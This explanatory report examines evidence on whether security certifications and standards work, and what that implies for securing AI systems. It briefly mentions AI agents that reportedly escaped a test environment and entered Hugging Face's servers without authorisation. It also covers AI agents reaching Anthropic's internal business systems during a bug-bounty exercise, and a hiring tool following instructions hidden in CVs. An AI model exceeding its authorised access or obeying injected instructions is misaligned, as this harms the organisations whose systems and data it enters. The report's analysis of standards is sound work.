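The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. To get the certificate, an organisation needs five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt installation of software updates. At the basic level the organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

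*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, estimated how much these controls would help small companies. The team randomly selected 200 of the 10,488 vulnerabilities recorded in a public database over two years. They studied the networks of a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel to find out which of the 200 applied to each. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would stop a remote attacker with widely available tools from exploiting the vulnerabilities.

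Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one of the companies. The controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69.3 per cent), partly deal with 40 (29.2 per cent) and do nothing about two (1.5 per cent). The companies were very different, but the controls would fully deal with between 62 and 72 per cent of the vulnerabilities at each. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the company would be safe only once the maker of the software or hardware had released a patch.

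This is a good result for five cheap measures, but it comes from an assessment on paper. Such and colleagues assumed that the companies would apply the controls almost perfectly and install every update as soon as it came out, and they acknowledge that real companies often don't. They also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. Since an attacker needs only one way in, controls that deal with 69 per cent of vulnerabilities won't necessarily stop 69 per cent of attacks.

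Official descriptions of the research are more favourable. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the British technology ministry commissioned from a consultancy, cites a 2015 report on the same research as evidence that the controls mitigate 99 per cent of vulnerabilities exploited over the internet. In the published article, the figure reaches 98.5 per cent only if the partial cases count as successes. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page goes further and claims protection against "almost all cyber threats", which would normally include phishing.

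The result may not carry over to attacks on AI models. Installing updates helped the four companies more than any other control, but no update reliably fixes prompt injection. Prompt injection is more like the two vulnerabilities that Such and colleagues could not mitigate, which came from inherent flaws in a product. They advised replacing the product in those cases, but that would not help a company much if every available language model has the same weakness.

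### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance data is useful because it records real losses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 2022, certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same cyber insurance policy. In a speech published in October 2024, the UK's cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, gave a newer figure of 92 per cent and said the scheme's benefits could now be proved.

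Organisations choose whether to get certified, so these impressive figures don't prove that certification itself improves security. Just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. That is less than 1 per cent, so certificate holders are unlikely to be typical. In a DSIT survey, 606 current and former holders rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. About three quarters of the current and former holders had also taken security measures beyond the five controls, such as hiring people to test their defences.

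A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that certification has no effect at all. Each year, 1 per cent of careful organisations make a claim, and so do 10 per cent of careless ones. If 95 per cent of certified organisations are careful but only 30 per cent of the others are, then

certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

uncertified: 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.3%

Certified organisations would make 80 per cent fewer claims, even though the certificate did nothing for them.

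Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the example works only if careful organisations are ten times safer than careless ones and make up nearly all of the certified group. But if careful organisations are that much safer, it is probably because they already have controls like the five in the scheme. The claims data would then be evidence that the controls work, but not that the certificate adds anything. Certificate holders told DSIT that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, although DSIT suspects some overconfidence.

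Many organisations that get Cyber Essentials certification receive cyber insurance at no extra cost. If the comparison includes those policies, some certified organisations may not have claimed because they forgot they were insured, while organisations that bought a policy deliberately would be more likely to use it.

Organisations that got certified because government contracts required it could provide better evidence. About 35 per cent of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey said this was their main reason for first getting certified, and it had little to do with how careful they were. If their claims fell after certification by more than those of similar companies without government contracts, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to selection. An overall figure of 80 or 92 per cent can't show whether this happened.

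Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers. DSIT's survey offers only weak support for this. Just 8 per cent of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57 per cent thought any change was too difficult to gauge.

### The shop with 35 flaws

A certificate may protect nobody if the organisation that holds it doesn't meet the requirements. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested how easily this can happen under the payment card standard, which every online shop that handles card data is supposed to meet. Each quarter, the shop answers a questionnaire about its own security, and a commercial company scans it remotely. Generally, only businesses with more than a million card transactions a year also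 need an auditor to visit.

The researchers built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. The industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers then signed up with six scanning companies, four of them approved by the industry's security council. For each company, they fixed only what it told them to fix and ordered new scans until the shop was certified.

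All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left seven of the 29 detectable flaws in place, and the most lenient left 25. None noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, or that its login pages were open to SQL injection, an attack programmers have known how to prevent for decades. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but four certified the shop anyway.

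Rahaman and colleagues suggest a reason for this leniency. A shop pays for its own scan, so a scanning company that is too strict may lose customers to an easier one. The security council can counter this pressure, since it approves the companies, tests them on its own flawed test sites and removes some from its list after complaints. But in this study the approved companies missed serious flaws too.

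The researchers also scanned 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a tool that looked for 17 of the flaws without disrupting the sites. Of these sites, 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. This figure overstates the danger, because the most common of these flaws, a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, would take an attacker some effort to exploit. It appeared on 63 per cent of the sites. The 14 per cent that sent sensitive information without encryption are more worrying. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each site.

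This evidence counts against the certifiers more than against the standard. Stevens and colleagues had found gaps in the text of the same standard, but most of the flaws in the test shop broke rules already in it. Rahaman and colleagues call the standard comprehensive and blame its enforcement. They did not check how many of the flawed sites had lost card data or test on-site audits, which might catch more flaws.

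AI systems will probably be harder to certify. A scanner can test for an open database by trying to connect to it, but tests for prompt injection don't give a simple yes or no answer.

### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into some internal business systems at Anthropic, an AI developer with several security credentials. Cathedral did this under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

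The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for tasks such as administration and sales. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said the agents had not reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

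The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call for American companies and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Both have an interest in the outcome, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data.

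An Anthropic spokesperson said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before the breach that headlines described as taking "under 12 hours", according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Washington Post*. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

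### What Anthropic's certificates covered

In July 2026, three months before the intrusion became public, Anthropic listed certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It also listed SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a service company's security controls. It is fair to say that Cathedral got into a certified company, but that does not mean the systems it got into were certified.

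Anthropic's list is for its commercial products, such as the version of Claude it sells to businesses. The list doesn't show whether the certificates also cover the software that its sales and human resources staff use. A Texas state document, TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), describes the business version of Claude as running in a production environment that had undergone a SOC 2 assessment. That environment serves customers, and by Anthropic's account Cathedral did not reach their conversations. If the other credentials had a similar scope, the intrusion would be evidence about uncertified systems.

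Suppose instead that the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate did cover the business systems. That standard includes controls for managing suppliers, so an auditor should have looked at how Anthropic chose and monitored the software. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, he called software from other companies a difficult problem for everyone but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. If he is right, Anthropic may not have followed the standard, an auditor may have missed this, or the standard's requirements may be too weak.

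Alternatively, Anthropic may have done everything the standard asks, and the suppliers' software may have had flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Such and colleagues found the same dependence on suppliers in the much smaller companies they studied, where most of the partly mitigated vulnerabilities needed a patch from someone else. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the suppliers or published the flaws, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

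ISO/IEC 42001 is the least relevant of the three credentials, because an auditor can award the certificate without testing any particular application. Even ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls in place. DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but it gives buyers reason not to assume that a company with ISO/IEC 27001 certification installs its updates on time.

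### When a breach counts against a standard

Articles about breaches often call the victim compliant because it held some certificate. The best-known example is the American retailer Target, which leaked the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 although it was officially compliant with the payment card standard. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the leak to insecure practices inside Target's network, which suggests that the company may not have been meeting the standard at the time. The attackers had first compromised another company in Target's supply chain. Cathedral's agents later did something loosely similar with Anthropic's software suppliers.

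A breach is good evidence against a standard only if the company's certificate covered the system the attacker entered, the company still met the requirements at the time, and those requirements were meant to prevent that kind of attack. News reports seldom establish all of this. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's servers without authorisation. The intrusion matters to the AI supply chain because many companies build on models that other developers host there. But the intrusion alone doesn't show which standards Hugging Face followed or whether a control in one of them would have stopped the agents.

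Even a well-documented breach at a fully compliant company would not prove that a standard is useless. Suppose 4 per cent of 10,000 companies would normally suffer a serious breach each year. If they all adopted a standard that halved the risk, the number breached would fall from 400 to 200. Journalists could truthfully report those 200 failures at compliant companies, but they would not report the 200 breaches that the standard prevented.

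Judging whether a security standard works requires comparing organisations that follow it with similar ones that don't. AI-assisted attacks could provide some of these comparisons. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, as Chowdhary recounts. The attackers and their tool were the same each time. If investigators published which standards each organisation followed and which organisations the hackers got into, readers would learn more than they can from another report of a breach at a single certified organisation. Thirty organisations would still be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

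### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial would remove the selection problem. A government could offer free certification, and help with the controls, to a random half of several thousand small companies. Researchers would then compare all the companies that got the offer, including those that declined it, with all the companies that didn't, because those that accept are likely to be more careful.

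The trial would have to be fairly large. If 4 per cent of companies suffer a serious breach in a year and certification halves that, researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the companies offered certification accepted it, they would need about 5,300 in each group. A third group could receive help with the controls but no certificate, which would show whether the certificate itself adds anything.

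Counting the breaches that companies report could be misleading, since a company with better logs will notice more of them. It would be fairer for the same testers to attack consenting companies in every group. This used to be very expensive, but AISI's tests suggest that AI models could now do much of the work cheaply. To evaluate an AI security standard, the testers would also have to attack the AI systems directly. Otherwise the results would mostly reflect how well each company protects its ordinary software.

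Researchers could start much more cheaply by repeating the flawed-shop experiment with a hospital chatbot. They could build one with known weaknesses, such as logs that nobody reads and access to records it doesn't need, and submit it to several bodies that assess systems against ETSI's baseline. Counting the weaknesses each assessor missed would show how much a certificate can be trusted before thousands of buyers start to rely on it, although it would not show how often real hospitals are breached.

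## What auditors, buyers and insurers need from a shared standard

Auditors, buyers and insurers have to judge the security of AI systems that somebody else built, and they usually can't inspect the model. Much of the case for shared standards depends on how much a standard helps them judge security.

### How an audit works

An auditor might check a hospital's appointment-booking chatbot against ETSI's requirement that a connected AI system may have only the access its function needs. The auditor and the hospital first agree which system and version the audit covers. The auditor then gathers evidence by reading the chatbot's list of permissions, interviewing the staff who set them, and trying to make the chatbot open records it shouldn't. Finally, the auditor compares this evidence with the requirement. If the chatbot can read blood test results, which it doesn't need to book appointments,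 the hospital fails on that point and has to fix it.

Without an agreed requirement, the last step would depend on the auditor's opinion. The hospital could fairly object that a different auditor would have passed it. It also couldn't have prepared for the audit, and nobody could tell whether next year's result was an improvement.

A shared standard needs audit procedures as well as fixed criteria. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that standards for AI security have multiplied, but that companies and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether anyone follows them. They want audit procedures that specify which documents to read, which technical tests to run, whom to interview and how to choose samples. They also want requirements that an auditor can measure. For example, an auditor can check a rule that requires encryption and access controls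 for a model's weights much more easily than a rule to "adequately protect" them. They concede that reliable testing tools don't yet exist for many attacks on AI.

### One purchase, with and without a common standard

Imagine that 20 hospitals each want to buy a booking agent, and that five companies sell one. If there is no common standard, each hospital writes its own security questionnaire and sends it to each company:

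20 × 5 = 100 questionnaires

If all the hospitals accept an assessment against the same standard, the five companies need only five assessments in total. A sixth company would add one assessment instead of 20 questionnaires.

The answers are hard to compare, which is a bigger problem than the paperwork. Suppose a hospital asks three companies how well their agents resist prompt injection. The first replies that its filter stops 99 per cent of known attacks. The second replies that outside testers who knew how its defences worked succeeded in 3 per cent of their attempts. The third says only that it takes prompt injection seriously. The first company's figure may look better than the second's only because its test was much easier. The hospital can't rank the three products from these replies.

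With a common test, all three companies would face the same scenarios, the same number of attempts and the same kind of attacker. The hospital could then see that attackers succeeded in, say, four scenarios out of 40 against one agent and nine against another. It would still have to check that the result applied to the version on sale, and that the agent would have similar access to the hospital's records as it had to records in the test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of measurement to asking for a car's braking distance rather than whether it has brakes.

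Buyers seem to have trouble checking suppliers. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), 10 of the 15 professionals interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Some felt that even visiting a supplier's offices wouldn't confirm it. Gekker and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37 per cent of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before using them.

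Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same duplication across borders, where a company may have to document one system several times for different countries. They expect small companies to suffer most, because large ones can more easily afford compliance departments. They cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, as a precedent for fixing this. It became a common requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules, without an international treaty.

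The case for a shared standard so far rests more on reasoning and precedent than on measured savings. It also supports a more exact standard than ETSI's baseline or CEN-CENELEC's draft, neither of which sets a common test of resistance to attack. Knowing that two suppliers have addressed the same list of topics is more useful than having 100 different questionnaires, but it is far from enough to compare how well their systems resist attack.

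### Where European law relies on standards

The EU's AI Act deliberately states its requirements for high-risk systems in abstract terms. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the EU relies on voluntary standards drafted by industry experts to make those requirements specific. Article 40, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives systems that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity.

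The presumption of conformity means that once a company follows a standard that the EU has cited, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a regulator suspects that a hiring tool is open to data poisoning, for example, it has to show that the tool falls short of the law. A provider that follows no such standard has to justify its own choice of defences, and it can't be sure in advance that the regulator will accept them.

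The Act also relies on standards for assessors. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, an outside body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is similarly presumed fit to assess AI systems. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42* notes that AI systems can also gain the presumption on security through certification under the EU's separate Cybersecurity Act.

The postponement of the high-risk requirements shows how much the EU depends on technical standards. The law firm Cooley reports that the missing standards had left companies unsure how to demonstrate conformity. The EU adopted the final text of the delay on 29 June 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the requirements for listed uses such as hiring now start in December 2027.

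Lawmakers evidently preferred delaying the law to applying it without standards. This is good evidence that companies and regulators want standards, although companies also had reason to welcome the delay because it postponed their new duties.

### State laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, refers to standards more loosely. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it doesn't name a standard they must follow. Two developers could therefore both comply while working to quite different levels of security, as long as each published its approach and kept to it.

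Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who checks a developer only against its own framework can establish whether the company keeps its promises. But a company that promised little could get a cleaner report than one that promised a lot and missed one target. To compare the two, auditors would need criteria that neither company had written.

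### Standards in Pentagon contracts

In the United States, the clearest move towards mandatory AI security standards is in defence purchasing. Section 1513 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover risks including data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats.

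The Pentagon must draw on NIST's existing publications as far as it can and extend its own schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which defence contractors show that they meet security requirements. It must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it to comply. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

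Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) calls the provision an important first. Earlier defence contracts suggest it could have real force. According to Freshfields, the Justice Department regularly settled cases in 2025 with companies that had accepted cyber security terms in their contracts without doing the work to comply. Such cases are much easier to bring when the contract refers to a definite list of requirements than when it requires "reasonable security".

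Congress has made compliance a condition of sale, but the list of requirements for AI is not yet settled. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress update to Congress within 180 days, which fell in mid-June 2026. Section 1512 called for a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, due by 31 August according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The same section requires a policy that addresses jailbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027.

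### How insurers use standards

An insurer has to decide whether to cover an AI agent, on what terms and at what price. Trout and colleagues argue that a standard helps with all three. A certificate lets the insurer sort applications quickly, and the audit behind it documents which controls the customer has. If the customer lied about a certificate or let it lapse, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. A standard also requires logs, which help both sides work out what happened in an incident.

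Their pricing formula, slightly simplified, is

premium = (cost of an incident × incidents per use × number of uses) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The full version also adjusts for the system's features, its sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. If an incident costs £50,000, one conversation in a million leads to an incident, and the agent handles 500,000 conversations a year, the expected annual loss is £25,000. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, the premium is £31,250. If tests convinced the insurer that incidents were half as likely, the premium would fall to £15,625.

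Insurers normally estimate the middle term from past claims. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because they change so fast that past claims soon involve products nobody uses any more. They want insurers to rely on repeated tests of each system instead. Different testers would have to use the same methods, or the insurer, like the hospital with its three answers, would have results it couldn't compare. Trout and colleagues also suggest larger discounts for designs such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from an agent's decisions, than for filters that a creative attacker might get past.

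They compare four published standards and frameworks:

| Standard or framework | Revised | Certificate available | Sets pass marks for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | probably every five years | yes | no |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | every few years | no | no |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | unknown | yes | no |
| AIUC-1 | every quarter | yes | yes |

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) released in 2025. To be certified, a company must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC-1 comes closer than the European texts to the common test that a hospital would want, and AIUC can update it far sooner than an ISO committee could.

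Three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this and acknowledge some of the standard's drawbacks, including that it is rigid and burdensome, keeps changing, and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud service. The lack of supplier controls matters to insurers because, according to the paper, three model providers are behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at many certified customers at once. Still, the paper's comparison gives so much weight to frequent updates and set scores that it was likely to favour AIUC-1. The standard is also too new to have a long record of claims.

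A certificate can't replace the insurer's own judgement. Trout and colleagues point out that the same certified agent is a much greater risk when it trades shares for a broker than when it summarises documents inside a law firm. Certification doesn't settle a lawsuit either. American courts weigh the cost of further precautions against their benefits, and seldom refer to ISO's information security standard when deciding what counts as reasonable.

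The main historical precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects a dangerous electrical arc, and the American electrical code required such devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Many other things changed in those 23 years, so the standard can't account for the whole decline. Hackers are also harder to guard against than electrical faults, because they can study a standard and look for ways around it.

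### Where security experts rank standards

*AI Security Priorities*, which researchers from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and several other institutions wrote together, tried to establish which work on AI security matters most. After five scoping interviews, the researchers held a workshop at which 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on it. They then calculated

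cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Writing technical standards ranked seventh on the published list of the most cost-effective priorities. The researchers left auditing protocols off that list, despite their having the second-highest score, and put them on the list of the most important priorities instead. Had they been included, standards would have ranked eighth. Standards are not on the list of the most important priorities, which begins with a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies.

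The importance ranking is weaker evidence against standards than it looks. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. Standards averaged 32.50, and the last project on the published list averaged 33.14. At most 14 people rated each project, so one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the average for standards by at least 6.4 points, ten times the gap.

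Auditing protocols scored 1.74 on cost-effectiveness and standards only 0.54, although their importance scores were fairly close, at 36.83 and 32.50. The scoring formula implies a combined figure for effort and existing work of about 60 for standards and 21 for auditing protocols. So standards scored lower mainly because they take more effort or because more people already work on them. This suggests that the next person to join the field would do more good by working out how to check compliance than by drafting another standard.

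Irregular has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells audits and red-teaming to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including those on standards and auditing, and that its staff helped design the method. RAND had independent reviewers who knew about these conflicts check whether the conflicts had influenced the results. Auditing protocols and specifications for red-teaming, the projects closest to Irregular's business, had the second- and third-highest scores for cost-effectiveness. This doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to treat those rankings with some caution. There were also few experts, and the researchers recruited them largely through professional networks.

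Gekker and colleagues support standards but accept much of the criticism of rigid ones. They want committees to review requirements regularly and to tell organisations how to handle threats that the current text doesn't cover, so that standards don't become checklists that soon go out of date.

### Doubts among people who deal with certificates

McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 people working in Ireland and the UK, in jobs ranging from cyber security to marketing, about compliance and trustworthy AI in general. Three of them said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed real-time assessment with technical tools. A certificate based on an annual audit doesn't cover a model that the supplier replaces a month later.

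All three were also among the 11 participants who complained about a lack of AI-specific standards, so they wanted a different kind of standard rather than none. Eight participants said they lacked tools for assessing AI systems, which agrees with Gekker and colleagues' point about auditing.

More worryingly, participants said that some external auditors discussed compliance with the company before writing anything official, which let the company sort out problems off the record. They also said that employees' bonuses could depend on getting the certificate. Two participants, both in IT infrastructure or cyber security, described financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. Rahaman and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they set up a deliberately flawed online shop and scanning companies certified it.

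A sample of fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks can't show how common these problems are. If they are common, a better standard won't fix them, because an auditor who wants to keep a client can be lenient about any set of requirements. But shared criteria make leniency easier to expose, since a second auditor can repeat the check and compare the results.

### A reply to the charge of lag

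Wasi and colleagues respond to the criticism that standards can't keep up with AI by arguing that critics wrongly assume companies stay agile without a standard. A company without one has to satisfy many separate sets of requirements, each of which can change at a different time. For example, the supplier of a booking agent might spend more time on 20 hospitals' revised questionnaires than on one revised standard.

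Wasi and colleagues propose a split similar to ETSI's between a baseline and companion documents. A stable core would specify what a supplier has to demonstrate, but not how, and would get a major new version every few years. Modules for particular fields could change faster. For security, the core might require every supplier to report the results of a prompt injection test, while a module would define the current test. They admit that very frequent updates would exhaust companies and force them to renew certificates constantly.

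This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having no standard does no harm. It only partly answers the criticism that standards lag, because the modules need updating just as companion documents do, and a hospital would have to check that two suppliers had used the same version. The proposal also covers security less than other subjects. Its three main measures are bias, energy use and the origin of data, and the short sample label in the paper has no entry for resistance to attack.

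The label would be machine-readable, and the supplier could sign it cryptographically. According to the paper, a signature proves only that nobody has altered the reported figures, not that the supplier ran a fair test. Buyers would therefore still need independent auditors to repeat the test.

### Faults and interests that a law can inherit

A law that relies on standards can take on their weaknesses. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, made this objection to the AI Act shortly before the EU gave it final approval. Casarosa thought the Act's security requirements lacked detail and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had too small a role. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would sit on the forum that advises the Commission on its requests for standards, and would then receive those requests. The Act also set no timetable for revising common specifications,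 the technical rules the Commission can adopt where harmonised standards are missing.

Casarosa's concern about the double role of CEN and CENELEC is fair, because a body that helps shape a request for standards can steer it towards what it can easily deliver. Some of Casarosa's other criticisms are weaker. The article says the Act's main security provision covers only training, but Article 15(5) also lists evasion and attacks on confidentiality, which target finished systems. The complaint that outsiders have no say applies much more to common specifications than to standards, which national bodies and groups such as trade unions help shape.

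Companies that build AI also have an interest in what a standard requires. A committee needs their engineers, who know how the systems work, but those engineers may prefer requirements that their employers' products already meet. Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can use standards to keep smaller competitors out.

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a provider can't rely on it for something the standard leaves out. If a cited standard didn't cover prompt injection, a regulator could still act against a hiring tool that follows instructions hidden in CVs. The regulator would have a harder time if the standard did address prompt injection but required very little, because the provider would then benefit from the presumption and the regulator would have to prove that the law requires more.

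Doing without standards wouldn't remove these problems. According to Casarosa, the Commission can write common specifications after consulting only the advisory forum, a less open process than the one for European standards. A hospital that writes its own questionnaire avoids the suppliers' influence but probably knows much less about AI security than they do.

Methods for controlling auditors' conflicts of interest are better tested than those for the people who draft standards. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating assessors, separating audits from consultancy and letting governments carry out spot checks. Trout and colleagues describe proposals for governments to license private verification bodies and revoke those licences if necessary. These measures do little about conflicts of interest among drafters, because many of the people who understand AI systems well enough to write the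 requirements work for the companies that must meet them.

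## Zero trust as a security norm for AI systems

Suppliers who help draft a standard can weaken it, but they have less control over habits that security staff learn from one another. Zero trust, the principle of checking every request for access, is the best-known proposal for such a habit to accompany AI standards. When Wylde recommended it for AI in 2023, it had been spreading through ordinary cyber security for more than a decade, so there is some record of how such a norm develops.

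### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by Finnemore and Sikkink on relations between states, divides the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, campaigners known as norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt the norm, often through an existing organisation. If they persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which more states adopt it because of international pressure, even if few people at home are asking for it. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm as a matter of course, as many drivers now do when they put on a seat belt.

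Zero trust fits the first two stages fairly well. The Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised the central idea in 2004, according to NIST's guidance, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020). John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, coined the name and set out the principle in 2010. In 2021, after hackers got into US government agencies through tampered SolarWinds software, an executive order required federal agencies to adopt zero trust. The Pentagon has set zero-trust targets for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (Campbell, 2026).

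Zero trust took 17 years to go from the Jericho Forum's campaign to a government order, while ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to write. This comparison slightly understates the norm's advantage, because any company could have acted on the idea in 2004, but nobody could follow ISO/IEC 27090 until it was published. Still, it suggests that a norm can be available early and spread slowly, which weakens the argument that norms are preferable because attacks on AI change within months.

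Zero trust has not reached the last stage either. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes it as increasingly common but adds that some of its practices, such as granting access only when someone needs it, are still not used everywhere.

adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes, criticises part of the theory as circular, because it infers a norm from people's behaviour and then explains the behaviour by the norm. It would be easy to make the same mistake about zero trust. A company that buys "zero trust" products may believe in the principle, or it may just want to sell to the Pentagon.

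### What happens when a government enforces a norm

*Questions of trust in norms for cyber security* (Wylde, 2022) starts from a puzzle that came up in conversations with senior security practitioners. They trusted zero trust when it was their own norm, but it was unclear whether they would still trust it once governments enforced it.

To study zero trust as a norm, Wylde combines two theories of trust into a list of twelve elements. These include a person's experience of zero trust, whether it fits the rules they already follow, and whether they think it works, serves the common good and promotes honesty. Wylde suggests that people in loosely organised workplaces may prefer a voluntary norm, while those in heavily regulated industries may expect an enforced one.

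This is plausible, but Wylde doesn't test it. The paper's preliminary evaluation applies the list to the US government's response to SolarWinds and treats a public consultation, for example, as a sign that officials were testing the policy. It includes no survey of practitioners and leaves the comparison between the voluntary and enforced versions to later research. Wylde's *Governance for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Interoperability* applies similar theory to United Nations documents on AI, but it is also conceptual, early-stage work.

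The dates also complicate Wylde's account, in which the SolarWinds breach drove the change from a practitioners' norm to an enforced one. NIST published its guidance in August 2020, four months before the breach became public. One co-author worked at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Wylde says was founded in 2021. Officials had therefore adopted the norm and written it down before the breach became public, and the breach then helped make it mandatory.

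Wylde's most useful point for AI is that people often approve of a norm without following it. Many people believe in keeping passwords secret and still share one with a cousin to watch films. Similarly, NIST reports that people commonly give AI agents their own login details, although security professionals have long warned against sharing passwords. For consumers, NIST proposes making the secure way to connect an agent the easy way too, because repeating the norm has not been enough.

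### How a zero trust system checks a request

Companies traditionally put a barrier around their network and trusted whatever was inside it. Rose and colleagues object that an attacker who gets past the barrier can then move freely from one system to the next. Under zero trust, an organisation assumes that an attacker is already inside and treats its own network as no safer than anyone else's.

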